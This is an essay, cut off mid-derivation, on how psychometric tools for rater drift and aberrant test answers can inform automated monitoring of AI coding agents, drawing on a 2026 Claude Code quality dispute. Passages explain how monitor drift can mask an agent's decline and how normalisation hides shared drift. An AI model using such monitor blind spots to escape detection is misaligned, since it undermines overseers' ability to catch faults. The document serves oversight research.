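# What rater drift detection can teach the monitoring of AI agents

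## What do inconsistent raters have in common with deviant AI agents?

Psychometrics, the statistics of testing, studies how to turn answers, essays and interviews into scores and how far to trust those scores. Two of its long-standing problems are that raters change their standards while they work and that some examinees give answers that fit badly with their overall performance. Companies that run AI agents now face a similar problem. An agent may write code for hours with little supervision, so a second automated system reviews what it did and flags whatever looks wrong. Many of the statistical difficulties are the same. Real deviance is rare, false alarms are common, and behaviour also changes for good reasons.

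Suppose a marker scores essays from 1 to 6 over a week. An essay with a sound argument and clumsy sentences gets a 4 on Monday, but one of the same quality gets a 3 on Friday. The instructions haven't changed, and each score looks defensible on its own, but the second student lost a point because their essay was marked later.

The coding case comes from *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026), which followed up a bug report about Pi, a program through which a language model reads and edits files. For each edit, Pi's editing tool accepts only the old text and the new text. Two newer models in Anthropic's Claude family, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes supplied both but added fields that do not exist, such as "requireUnique" or "matchCase". Pi rejected those calls and asked the model to try again. When Ronacher continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 made this error about 20% of the time. None of the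 older Claude models showed this fault.

The marker and the coding agent have both changed their behavior, and a single score or edit would not have revealed the change. But the marker gives judgments and the coding agent receives them, and psychometricians have separate tools for each role.

### Raters, severity and drift

A rater is a person or model that assigns scores or categories to someone else's work. Severity is a rater's systematic tendency to give lower scores than other raters would give the same work. Thomas Eckes's chapter in the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009) describes two trained raters who marked the same 21 essays from a German language examination on a four-level scale. They agreed on only five essays, and the same rater gave the higher level on all 16 others. The two raters put the essays in a broadly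 similar order (the correlation was .66) and differed mainly in severity.

Unlike that example, rater drift involves time. It is a change in how a rater scores work of the same quality. *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process* (Quellmalz, 1980) used the term more narrowly, for a progressive departure from shared criteria within one scoring session, and called differences between sessions "scale instability". Later researchers widened the term. *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT* (Wolfe, Myford and colleagues, 2007) looked for changes in severity, accuracy and the use of individual score categories among readers of the AP English literature exam. The marker who slid from 4 to 3 has drifted in severity. A marker who stops giving 1s and 6s has also drifted, even if the average score stays the same.

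### One item, one probability

For examinees the starting point is a prediction of how they ought to answer. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models giving the probability of each answer from a respondent's ability and an item's properties. The simplest of them uses a single property of the item, its difficulty:

P(correct) = logistic(ability − difficulty) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

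Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, in logits. If an examinee has an ability of 1.5 logits and an item has a difficulty of 0.5, the difference is 1, and the examinee's chance of answering correctly is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half.

String many items together and the model yields an expectation about the whole set of answers. A strong examinee should get nearly all the easy items and some of the hard ones. Someone who misses easy items and solves hard ones has produced an aberrant response pattern, meaning a set of answers that is improbable given the respondent's estimated ability. The total score hides this completely. There are 184,756 different ways to get 10 items right out of 20. (Bracey and Rudner (1992), in *Person-Fit Statistics*, print 194,756, evidently a slip.)

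Bracey and Rudner also pass on a list of people who produce odd patterns. Only the cheats among them have done anything wrong, which is a reason to be less suspicious of such patterns. The list also includes guessers and examinees who get bored halfway, find the format confusing at the start, or work too slowly to reach the last items. Bracey and Rudner add people who put their answers in the wrong rows of the answer sheet, had unusual schooling, do not speak English well, or read the questions too creatively.

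### Agents as examinees, monitors as raters

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as calls to software tools. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads, writes and runs code on a developer's machine. An agent's trace is the record of what it did, in order, and what it saw. A monitor is an automated system that reads traces and flags those that look deviant. A flag signals that someone should examine a case, without identifying the cause. When deviance is rare, even a good monitor can flag more normal cases than deviant ones.

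An agent resembles an examinee because the monitor or its operator compares the agent's pattern of behaviour with what is expected. A monitor resembles a rater because it applies a standard that can shift. Many monitors are also language models, so an update can change the monitor just as it can change the agent.

Either the agent or the monitor can change while the other stays fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a monitor passing a trace follows the curve above, with the quality of the agent's work in place of ability and the monitor's severity in place of difficulty. If quality is 1 logit above severity, the monitor passes 73% of traces. The pass rate falls to 62% whether the agent's work gets worse by half a logit or the monitor gets harsher by the same amount, so someone who sees only the pass rate can't tell which happened. It is more worrying if the agent gets worse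 while the monitor becomes equally more lenient, because the pass rate stays at 73% and nobody investigates.

Testing programmes avoid this problem by reusing the same material. Donoghue and Sgammato's *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* describes the common practice of having raters rescore responses from an earlier occasion. Such material is called an anchor set. Because it stays fixed, it cannot be the cause of a change in the results. A monitor's operator can do the same by having the monitor rescore a batch of stored traces.

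A dispute in the spring of 2026 showed how easily the two sides are confused. In *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, Nolan (2026) reported that heavy users of Claude Code complained it had become careless. The most widely shared evidence was a log analysis that appeared to come from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to the analysis, the agent had moved from reading widely before it changed anything to editing almost at once. The website VibeCodeHQ reports that the agent read 6.6 files for every file it edited between January 30 and February 12, and 2.0 by mid-March, based on logs of 234,760 tool calls.

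Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the analysis probably misread part of the data. He said the model was reasoning as much as before, but Anthropic had stopped showing users its full reasoning. So the trace can change, as well as the agent and the monitor. An exam rater would face the same problem if pages were missing from an answer booklet. Cherny's objection weakens any estimate of how deeply the model was thinking, but it seems to matter much less for a count of files read, which does not depend on visible reasoning.

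According to VibeCodeHQ, Laurenzo had Claude Opus 4.6 analyse the logs of its own sessions, so the same model was both examinee and rater. This probably did not distort the ratio, because counting file reads leaves little room for a shifting standard. It would be a real concern for a looser category such as "avoiding responsibility", which Laurenzo's analysis also tracked.

### Where the comparison is weak

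Raters score shared material on a fixed scale. In Eckes's examination, two raters marked each essay using the same three criteria and four levels, and one additional rater re-marked two essays from every colleague's pile so that all the raters could be compared. The AP readers gave each essay only one rating, so Wolfe and colleagues had a panel agree on scores for a set of benchmark essays, then sent copies to the readers during the marking. Agents in ordinary use have no such shared material or fixed scale. One developer asks for a new feature and another for a small repair, with no common set of items for scoring both. Reads per edit is an improvised item whose difficulty is unknown. Two weeks of small repairs could lower the ratio even if the agent had not changed.

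A rater's severity is measured by comparison with other raters, which works because human raters mostly go wrong separately. Agents, however, can be copies of one model, and an update changes every copy at once, so comparing the copies with each other would not reveal the change. Monitors have the same problem. Eckes warns that high agreement between raters does not imply accuracy, since two raters may agree because they are equally harsh. Two monitors that run on the same model could agree for the same reason. But copying also makes it possible to compare a model directly with its earlier version, which can't be done with a human rater. Ronacher, for example, could run old and new models on the same editing tool.

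Quellmalz's "progressive" drift suits a marker who gradually tires or becomes harsher, but an agent's behaviour can change abruptly. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the problems with Claude Code came from three changes, each released on a particular day. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26 it released a feature to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had acted as it did. On April 16 the company added an instruction to write more briefly. A method that assumes behaviour changes little from one day to the next will handle such jumps badly.

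The three changes affected the software and settings around the model but not the model itself, and developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface saw no effect. "The agent" therefore has to mean the model together with its surrounding software and settings. Unlike an examinee, who is the same person in the morning and the afternoon, an agent in this sense can have different parts from one session to the next.

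### Four questions behind one flag

People who argue about an agent's behaviour often merge four questions that need separate answers: whether this case is unusual, whether this source has changed, whether the change is bad, and what caused it.

A case is unusual if it differs from what the model of normal behaviour predicts. This is easy to check for Ronacher's faulty calls, because the form allows two fields and the call has three. Most behaviour can't be checked against such a clear rule. An edit made after reading two files is ordinary for a programmer, and a monitor that looked at Claude Code's sessions one by one might have flagged none of them.

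Determining whether the source has changed requires comparing many cases from two points in time, or from two versions. A source can change while every case stays within the normal range, as with the reads per edit. It can also be odd from the beginning and never change, like an examinee with unusual schooling. Noise makes the comparison hard even for an insider. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March and at first found them difficult to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Its own tests did not reproduce the problem. Each of the three changes affected a different share of users on a different schedule, and together they looked like a vague general decline.

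A real change may be harmless. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that raters became slightly more severe on short English answers, and either more or less severe on essays, depending on the trait. The cumulative effect on students' results was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points long. With agents, the harm can depend on the software that runs them. The edits inside the faulty calls that Ronacher inspected were correct to the last character. Pi rejected the calls and lost time, while Claude Code would have silently dropped the unknown fields and continued.

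Sometimes the answer depends on what people want from the agent, which no statistic computed from traces can settle. Anthropic deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning after users complained of long waits. Its tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much less delay. Users disliked the result, and on April 7 the company reversed the decision, calling it the wrong tradeoff.

Causes are the hardest thing to establish, and psychometrics helps less than one might hope. Bracey and Rudner recount a study of a state testing programme in which schools in different regions had very different rates of unusual answer patterns. The researchers suggested that the local curriculum matched the test badly, but gave no evidence for preferring that to several other explanations. Ronacher admits to much the same problem. The leading guess is that Anthropic trained the newer models inside a program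 like Claude Code, which accepts stray fields without penalty. Removing earlier reasoning from the session halved the failures, and a strict mode, which appears to stop the model from producing fields outside the form, ended them. These results bear on the mechanism but do not show how the behaviour arose.

In the Claude Code dispute, some users and competitors blamed a shortage of computing power, which Anthropic denied. Even with its own source code and release history, the company needed more than a week to find and confirm the bug of March 26, partly because an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions. Anthropic's explanation also only partly fits Laurenzo's figures. By mid-March, when the ratio had fallen to 2.0, only the lower reasoning default was in place, and Laurenzo dated the start of the shift to late February, before that default took effect. The difference may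 come from an earlier change, since Cherny mentioned that the model had been setting its own amount of reasoning for each task since early February, or from different work in those weeks.

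## How do testing programmes detect a rater whose standards change?

Testing programmes fit a statistical model that estimates each rater's severity separately from the examinees' ability and the items' difficulty, so that they can tell a harsher rater from a weaker batch of essays. They then check whether each rater's severity changes over time.

### The many-facet Rasch model

For a single test item, the chance of a correct answer depended on ability minus difficulty. An essay mark depends on more than that. Eckes's chapter for the Council of Europe uses the word "facet" for any part of the measurement situation that may affect scores systematically. A multiple-choice test has two facets, examinees and items. A marked essay adds the rater, and a recorded interview has at least five facets, because the interviewer and the scoring criteria matter too. J. M. Linacre gave the first full account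 of a model for such data in 1989. For examinees, items and raters the formula is:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = ability − item difficulty − rater severity − threshold_k

P_k is the probability that the rater awards category k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the category just below it. The logarithm of their ratio is measured in logits and is zero when the two categories are equally likely. As before, ability raises the mark and difficulty, here that of the essay task, lowers it. The rater's severity lowers this logarithm by the same amount for every examinee and at every step of the scale. The threshold belongs to the scale and can differ between steps, since going from 1 to 2 may take much less than going from 5 to 6, whoever is marking. Some versions of the model, such as the one in *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects*, give every item its own set of thresholds.

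All the terms share one scale, so a harsh rater has the same effect as a hard question. An examinee who draws a rater of severity 0.5 logits can expect the same score as one who draws an average rater and a task 0.5 logits harder. A programme that knows its raters' severities can report estimated abilities instead of raw marks, so that examinees don't gain from drawing a lenient rater.

Now let a rater become harsher. Suppose that, for a certain essay, a rater is equally likely to give a 2 or a 3 on a four-level scale. If the rater's severity rises by 0.5 logits, the log-odds fall from 0 to −0.5. The chance of the higher category, given that the rater picks one of the two, falls from 50% to 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or about 38%. What happens across the whole scale depends on the thresholds. If they lie at −2, 0 and 2 logits, the chances are:

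| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6% | 44% | 44% | 6% | 2.50 |
| After | 12% | 53% | 32% | 3% | 2.26 |

The average drops by about a quarter of a level.

### Adding time to the model

The basic model assumes that a rater's severity stays the same for the whole project, which is often too strict. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, reviews several studies that found changes over time. Lunz and Stahl followed examiners of essays and oral examinations over three grading periods and found significant instability in two of them. Myford found that judges of dramatic performances changed over a month, regardless of their expertise. Congdon and McQueen found differences in severity on each of seven marking days in a large examination, although all the raters had been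 trained.

The simplest fix is to subtract one more term, with one value for each period, such as an hour, a day or a marking session. This term shows whether the raters as a group have become harsher, but not which raters changed. If one rater becomes harsher by half a logit and another becomes more lenient by the same amount, the group value stays the same.

To find individuals, an analyst can add a rater-by-time interaction:

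log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = ability − difficulty − severity_r − time_t − interaction_rt − threshold_k

The interaction is the part of a rater's severity on a given day that neither the rater's usual severity nor the group's shift that day explains. For a rater who moves in step with everyone else it is close to zero. The alternative is to drop these three separate terms and estimate a fresh severity for each rater in each period:

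log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = ability − difficulty − severity_rt − threshold_k

The model with an interaction term and the model with separate severities are mathematically the same, since severity_rt is severity_r + time_t + interaction_rt. But the interaction term compares a rater with colleagues, while separate severities compare a rater with their own past. *Formulation of Grade Response Multilevel DRIFT Model* calls the version with separate severities the "separate model" and notes that it traces each rater's trend but doesn't identify the cause. In 2001, Hoskens and Wilson let severity differ by item as well, so that a rater can drift on one question and hold steady on another.

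Separate severities lead to a simple test. Suppose a rater's estimated severity is 0.10 in the first week and 0.60 in the second, each with a standard error of 0.15. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.212, and

z = 0.5 / 0.212 = 2.36

This exceeds the usual cut-off of 1.96, so the programme flags the rater. A rater whose standards had not changed would produce a difference this large, in either direction, about 2% of the time.

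### Which kinds of drift the statistics find

A rater's accuracy and use of the scale can change, as well as their severity. *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (Wolfe, Moulder and Myford, 2001) describes three pairs of effects. Primacy and recency are shifts in severity that favour or penalise work depending on whether the rater reads it early or late. Changing centrality or extremism means that the rater increasingly uses the middle categories of the scale or those at the ends. Practice and fatigue are changes in accuracy, which improves as the rater gains experience or declines as the rater tires.

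A simulation study applied Rasch procedures to ratings in which the drifting raters were known. The procedures were useful for detecting primacy, recency and changes in centrality or extremism, particularly when the effects were moderate or large. Practice and fatigue were much harder to detect, and the chance of detecting them exceeded one half only when the effect was very large. For every type of drift, the rate of false flags on normal raters stayed close to the intended rate, so the weakness was missed cases.

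A rater who becomes erratic may still be right on average, so the mean score does not move. The change appears in the scatter of the residuals, the gaps between the rater's scores and those the model predicts. A common index divides the sum of the squared residuals by the sum the model predicts, so a rater as consistent as expected gets a value near 1. *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests*, a study of an exercise for managerial posts, accepted values between 0.78 and 1.22 as good consistency. But the index is noisy, which may be why accuracy is so hard to track. With 50 ratings in each of two periods, its standard error is roughly √(2/50) = 0.2 per period, or 0.28 for the difference. The unexplained variation in a rater's scores would therefore have to grow by roughly 55% before the change stood out.

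*Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) proposed indices for detecting changes in raters' accuracy and in their use of score categories. It tested them on ratings from the 2002 Advanced Placement English Literature examination, which American school pupils can take for university credit. As the scoring went on, some raters showed statistically significant changes in accuracy, and others changed how they used the score categories. Statistical significance is a poor guide to importance, however, because a rater with thousands of scores can show a significant change too small to alter anyone's grade.

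In a thesis, Park followed raters month by month on a teacher certification test and a high school writing test, where the models detected changes in rater behaviour. Park then used simulation to measure how much drift harms the sorting of essays into their proper categories. Changes in severity had only a minimal effect, but changes in discrimination, a rater's ability to tell better work from worse, did more damage. This is a problem for detection, because in the simulation by Wolfe, Moulder and Myford the statistics tracked severity best and tended to miss losses of accuracy, which seem closer to the more harmful kind of drift.

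In Park's simulation, however, the model that did the sorting could estimate how strict each rater was and allow for it. A programme that reports raw marks makes no such allowance, so a drift in severity directly changes the student's result. Park also found that the IRT models underestimated discrimination when essay quality was not normally distributed, so a low estimate does not necessarily mean that the rater is imprecise.

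### Letting today's severity depend on yesterday's

The separate model treats each period as if nothing were known about the rater beforehand. This throws information away, because a rater who was strict on Monday will probably be strict on Tuesday. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, builds the connection in:

severity_rt ~ Normal(severity_r,t−1, σ_r)

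Each severity comes from a normal distribution centred on the rater's previous severity. Each rater has their own standard deviation, σ_r, which measures how much they drift. It is close to zero for a steady rater and large for one whose severity changes a lot.

Suppose we knew that the rater in the earlier example had a severity of exactly 0.10 last week. This week's ratings alone give an estimate of 0.60, with a standard error of 0.15. If σ_r is also 0.15, last week's severity and this week's ratings get equal weight, and the combined estimate is 0.35. If σ_r is 0.5, last week's severity gets little weight, and the combined estimate is 0.56. The full model has to estimate all these quantities together, but the logic is the same. Smoothing reduces noise but also shrinks any genuine jump in severity.

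Uto measured the gain by simulating 100 to 500 examinees, five or ten raters and three or five periods, with 50 repetitions of each combination. The typical error (root mean square error) in a period's severity was 0.165 when the model made severity depend on the past and 0.244 when it did not. These are about 0.28 and 0.41 logits, because Uto's formula multiplies ability and severity by 1.7. The dependence reduced the error in every combination. The reduction was 0.079 when every rater marked every essay, 0.089 with three raters per essay and 0.124 with two, which is encouraging for real programmes, where two is common. But Uto generated the data from the model being tested, so these conditions were about as favourable as they could be.

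A trial with real essays is more convincing. Ten raters marked essays by 134 Japanese university students on a five-level scale over four days, each marking a quarter of the essays a day in a different random order. Uto then recruited five more raters and asked one to grow steadily harsher, one to grow steadily more lenient and one to alternate between harsher and more lenient from day to day. The other two were asked to keep their standards steady but favour certain categories, one giving mostly 2, 3 and 4 and the other mostly 1, 3 and 5. The estimates reproduced all five patterns. They also showed that one of the ten uninstructed raters changed severity each day. The version of the model with dependence on the past fit the data better on two standard measures, both with and without the five instructed raters.

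The analyst still has to set a prior distribution for σ_r, which expresses how much drift to expect. When Uto chose a prior that strongly favoured stability, the estimates smoothed away real changes wherever data were sparse. With a loose prior, simulated raters who were stable appeared to drift. Uto settled on a middle value, which also fitted the real essays best of the four values tried. A single σ_r per rater probably works least well for a rater who is steady for weeks and then changes suddenly once, because the steady weeks lower σ_r and a low σ_r shrinks the estimated change. The releases that changed Claude Code in the spring of 2026 followed this pattern.

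### The influence of the previous essay

A rater may also score an essay differently because of the one that came just before it. Averages over a day would usually hide this. In October 2026 a new model put the order of marking into the equation. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, let a rater's severity towards the current subject depend on the ability of the subject just before:

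local severity ~ Normal(ρ_r × ability of the previous subject, ω_r²)

Here ρ_r measures how strongly the rater reacts to the previous case, and ω_r² measures how erratic the rater is from one subject to the next. If ρ_r is 0.2 and the previous essay came from a student 1.5 logits above average, the rater will on average be 0.3 logits harsher on the next one. If ρ_r is negative, the rater is more lenient after strong work. Neither effect is a lasting change of standards, and if the same essays were read in another order, different students would gain or lose.

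The model also lets discrimination change along the sequence. Discrimination multiplies the difference between ability and the obstacles to a higher mark. If it falls from 1 to 0.5, an essay one logit above a threshold sees its chance of the higher category drop from 73% to 62%, while an essay one logit below sees its chance rise from 27% to 38%. Average severity stays the same, but good and bad work become harder to tell apart, roughly as we would expect with fatigue. Mignemi and colleagues model discrimination as a smooth curve, so it can rise while raters warm up and fall as they tire.

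This directly represents practice and fatigue, the effects that were hardest to detect in the 2001 simulation. However, the curve is an average over all raters, so it can show that marking gets worse late in the sequence but not whose marking does. The model also keeps each rater's underlying severity on an item constant, so it cannot represent someone who becomes harsher week by week. An examiner who suspects slow hardening would still need Uto's older model. The data must also include the exact order in which each rater worked. Mignemi and colleagues had this in their main application, where many people rated a few properties of odours presented in a recorded order.

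### What the data must contain

None of these models work unless the raters are connected by shared material, either directly or through a chain of colleagues whose marking overlaps. If two raters mark separate piles of essays and one gives lower scores, that rater may be harsher or may have the weaker pile. More data of this kind cannot settle which, because adding 0.5 to the rater's severity and 0.5 to the ability of everyone in the pile leaves every predicted probability unchanged.

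Shared material costs money because somebody has to mark the same work again. Wind and Ge (2021), in *Detecting Rater Biases in Sparse Rater-Mediated Assessment Networks*, note that most scoring procedures have only one or two ratings for each performance. These procedures link raters through a limited overlap in the work they mark or through a common set of multiple-choice questions, which makes biased raters harder to detect. Park describes two large American testing programmes, Praxis for teachers and TOEFL for learners of English, in which two raters mark each essay and a third steps in if they disagree by two points or more. *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT* used benchmark essays to link readers, and recorded when each reader started and finished every packet, since drift can't be dated without a record of time.

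Each period also needs enough ratings. For a two-category decision at even odds, with abilities already known, the standard error of a severity estimate is about 2/√n logits, where n is the number of ratings, so the standard error of 0.15 in the worked example requires about 178 ratings each week. In *Expert judgement of collaborative cloud classroom quality and its criteria*, five experts gave about 27 ratings each, and the standard errors of their severities ranged from 0.37 to 0.49 logits. If a rater had a standard error of 0.39 in each of two periods, only a shift of about 1.1 logits would be significant, more than twice the shift in the example. The five raters in the *In-Basket Tests* study had standard errors of 0.04. With that precision in both periods, a shift of 0.11 logits would be significant.

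Shorter periods date a change more exactly, but each contains fewer ratings, so a programme that checks every hour may mostly be measuring noise. With 500 examinees and five raters, the error in Uto's severity estimates rose from 0.081 to 0.160 when the same marking was divided into five periods instead of three. The error also rose in four of the other five comparisons of this kind.

### When every rater drifts together

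The last requirement is an origin that stays fixed across periods. Logit scales have no natural zero, so the analyst has to choose one, often by making the raters' severities average zero. This is harmless within one period, but if the analyst does it again in every period, it removes any drift that all raters share from the estimates.

Suppose two raters have severities of −0.2 and 0.2 logits in the first week. In the second week both become harsher by half a logit, so their true severities are 0.3 and 0.7. Each week they mark essays from a new group of students, whose average ability is always 1.0 logits. If the analyst sets the average severity to zero in each week, the severity estimates for the second week are again −0.2 and 0.2, and the new students' average ability is estimated at 0.5 instead of 1.0. The harsher marking therefore appears as lower student ability. Both raters' z statistics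 are zero, and the model fits the marks as well as it would with the true values.

Wolfe and Chiu (1999) point out in *Measuring change across multiple occasions using the Rasch Rating Scale Model* that when one facet of a measurement changes over time, the change is hard to separate from changes in the others. Some models deal with this by assuming that one facet stays constant. *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Longitudinal Ratings*, for example, is about growth in examinees and holds the raters fixed over time, at least in its first version. This is reasonable if the raters are steady, but if they all became more lenient during a school year, their leniency would probably appear in the analysis as progress by the pupils.

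The problem is worse when nearly all raters drift. If nine of ten raters become harsher by 0.5 logits while the tenth keeps to the original standard, the average shift is 0.45. After the analyst resets the average to zero, the nine appear to have moved by 0.05 and the tenth by −0.45. With the standard errors from the earlier example, the tenth rater's z is −2.12, so the test flags the only rater who has not changed as having become lenient.

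The same problem can affect test items. *Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations* simulated tests in which some items became easier and measured how much the difficulty of the unchanged items appeared to shift. If students do better on the altered items, their estimated ability rises, and the unchanged items can then appear harder than before.

Having both raters mark the same essays in different weeks can solve the problem. In the two-rater example, the lenient rater could mark essay X in the first week and the harsh one could mark it in the second, with the order reversed for essay Y. The severity applied to X then rises by 0.9, from −0.2 to 0.7, and the severity applied to Y rises by 0.1, from 0.2 to 0.3. The average of the two rises, 0.5, is the shared drift, and half the difference between them, 0.4, is the gap between the raters. Uto's real-data trial had a similar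 overlap on a larger scale, since each rater read the 134 essays in a different order and so different raters marked most essays on different days. The calculation works only if the analyst fixes the origin once for all periods together, rather than separately for each period.

Benchmark essays with agreed scores and rescored old responses serve the same purpose, if the agreed or earlier scores are sound. Randomly assigning essays to periods is a weaker substitute. It makes average ability roughly equal across periods, so a general fall in marks suggests that the raters have become harsher, but it fails once stronger students start to sit the test later in the year. An outside reference matters even more for a panel of language-model judges that all run on one model.

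## How is one aberrant set of answers detected, and when does the test mislead?

An analyst detects rater drift by comparing a rater's scores from different periods. An examinee usually takes a test only once, so aberrant answering has to be detected from a single set of answers. A person-fit statistic measures how well those answers agree with an IRT model or with the answers of other examinees. One of the most popular is l_z, which Drasgow, Levine and Williams published in 1985.

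### From probabilities to l_z

An IRT model gives each item a probability P that this examinee answers correctly. If the answers are independent once ability is known, the probability of the whole pattern is a product, with P for each correct answer and 1 − P for each wrong one. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

l = Σ [X log P + (1 − X) log(1 − P)]

X is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A low l means an improbable pattern, but longer tests have lower values whoever sits them, so l needs a point of comparison. Its expected value comes from putting P in place of X. When we subtract this from l, the terms without X cancel:

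l − E(l) = Σ (X − P) × w, where w = log(P / (1 − P))

Each item contributes the gap between the answer and its probability, multiplied by the log-odds of success. Failing an easy item gives a negative contribution, and so does passing a hard one. The last step is to divide by the standard deviation. An answer with probability P has variance P(1 − P), so

l_z = Σ (X − P)w / √(Σ w²P(1 − P))

Suppose an examinee of known ability takes a five-item test, and their chances of passing the items are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The table gives each item's contribution for two answer patterns that both have a total score of 2.

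| Chance of success | Log-odds | Only the two easiest right | Only the two hardest right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.22 | −1.98 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.28 | −1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.28 | −1.11 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 0.22 | −1.98 |

Before rounding, the contributions add up to 0.99 for the first pattern and −6.17 for the second. The standard deviation is 1.22 for both, so l_z is about +0.8 and −5.1, respectively. Under the model, the first pattern has a probability of 26% and the second has a probability of 0.02%.

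The middle item contributes nothing to l_z, whether the answer is right or wrong, because the two are equally likely. So l_z will hardly change if someone has seen the answers only to items they had an even chance of passing. It also ignores the order of the answers, which running-sum (CUSUM) methods take into account.

Analysts have often treated l_z as a standard normal variable when deciding which values to flag. About 5% of normal examinees should then fall below −1.645. Five items are far too few for this approximation. In the example, l_z has only nine possible values, and 52% of normal examinees get the highest, 0.82. The −1.645 cutoff flags 7.5% of normal examinees instead of 5%. The approximation is much less accurate further into the tail. It implies that a value of −5.07 or lower occurs about once in five million examinees, but on this test it occurs once in 2,500.

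### Infit, outfit and a statistic without a model

Infit, the index used above for erratic raters, also works for examinees. It is the ratio of observed to predicted squared residuals. Outfit divides each squared residual by its expected value, P(1 − P), and averages the results over items. Both are close to 1 when the answers are about as random as the model predicts. In the example, the pattern with the two easiest items right has an infit of 0.47 and an outfit of 0.34, while the pattern with the two hardest right has an infit of 4.2 and an outfit of 5.4.

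A single surprising answer can raise outfit sharply. If an examinee fails an item with a 99% chance of success, that item alone contributes 99. On a 50-item test where the other 49 items contribute 1 each on average, one careless slip raises outfit to almost 3. Infit is less sensitive to such a slip because it sums the squared residuals and their expected variances across all items before dividing one total by the other.

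*Simplicity Above Elegance* (Sinharay, 2026) points out that l_z, infit and outfit belong to one family. Each statistic, minus its expected value, is a weighted sum of the residuals X − P. The weight is the log-odds for l_z and 1 − 2P for infit, and both change sign at P = 0.5. The problems with l_z described below therefore affect the whole family to some degree.

H^T, which Sijtsma proposed in 1986, compares an examinee with the other examinees and needs no IRT model. The covariance between two examinees is the share of items they both passed minus the product of the shares each passed. H^T is the sum of one examinee's covariances with all the others, divided by the largest sum that their total scores allow. Suppose that on the five-item test one examinee passes only the easiest item, another the two easiest, another the three easiest and another the four easiest, while a fifth passes only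 the two hardest. The fifth gets an H^T of −1, and the others get between 0.23 and 0.44.

In *A Comment on the HT Person Fit Statistic*, Linacre (2012) reports that Karabatsos compared 36 person-fit statistics in 2003 and found .22 to be the best cut-off for H^T. That cut-off would flag only the fifth examinee here. Linacre doubts that one cut-off suits every test and suggests that each data set may need a small simulation to find its own. H^T also requires a complete table of everyone's answers to the same items, which agents doing different jobs for different people do not provide.

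### Which statistic, for which kind of aberrance?

In Karabatsos's comparison, H^T was the best of the 36 statistics overall and among the best for each of five types of aberrance and on short, medium and long tests. But *Adjusted Rasch Person Fit Statistics* found that H^T clearly beat four Rasch-based statistics only on tests of 20 and 30 items, not on tests of 10. This makes sense, since a covariance over ten items is a very noisy measure of whether two people find the same things hard. Most such comparisons use simulated answers, so H^T may not have the same advantage with real examinees.

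Test length matters for l_z too. Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly (2024), in *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics*, simulated a million sets of answers each for tests of 12, 36 and 72 items. One examinee in ten was aberrant, on either a sixth or a third of the items. Some of these examinees lacked motivation and guessed at the easiest items with a 20% chance of success. The others had seen the hardest items in advance and answered them correctly 90% of the time. Detection improved with the length of the test and with the share of affected items.

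Aberrant answers are easier to detect in a longer test. If the share of affected items stays the same, the expected drop in the numerator of l_z grows in proportion to the number of items, while the numerator's standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. Going from 12 items to 72 makes the drop about 2.4 times as large relative to the standard deviation.

Those simulated cheats and guessers were fairly easy to detect because their aberrant answers fell on the items that l_z weights most heavily. Gorney and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are extreme. An examinee who has seen every answer is much harder to detect, because all the answers are correct and a person-fit statistic cannot distinguish this examinee from a brilliant one.

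Meijer and Sijtsma concluded in their 2001 review that the usefulness of a person-fit statistic depends heavily on its intended application. More recent papers by Sinharay and by Gorney and colleagues agree, describing l_z and its relatives as tests for misfit in general and recommending more specific methods when the programme is looking for a particular problem, such as advance knowledge of certain items.

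### Estimating ability hides some of the misfit

In practice, the analyst has to estimate the examinee's ability, so far treated as known, from the same answers that l_z tests. The usual estimate is the ability that makes those answers most likely, so it hides some of the misfit. The null distribution of l_z is therefore narrower than the standard normal curve, and the usual threshold flags too few people. Snijders proved in 2001 that this problem remains however long the test is.

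Sinharay gives a simple expression for the correct variance of the numerator of l_z:

variance = Σ w²P(1 − P) − (standard error of ability)² × (Σ P′w)²

P′ is the slope of the item's curve, which is how fast the chance of success rises with ability. The first term is the variance l_z normally uses. The second term is a square times a square, so it can only make the variance smaller.

How much smaller depends on the examinee. On a 50-item Rasch test with ten items at each of the example's five difficulties, l_z needs no correction for the examinee in the example, because the easy items' positive terms in Σ P′w cancel the hard items' negative ones. For an examinee who is 2.2 logits stronger and has an even chance on the hardest items, subtracting the second term, 4.5, from the usual variance, 11.4, leaves 6.9. The real standard deviation of l_z is then 0.78 instead of 1. A threshold meant to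 flag 5% of normal examinees at this level flags 1.7%, and one meant to flag 1% flags about 0.14%. The same is true for an examinee 2.2 logits weaker than the one in the example, since the test is symmetric.

Snijders reached the same variance by changing the weights:

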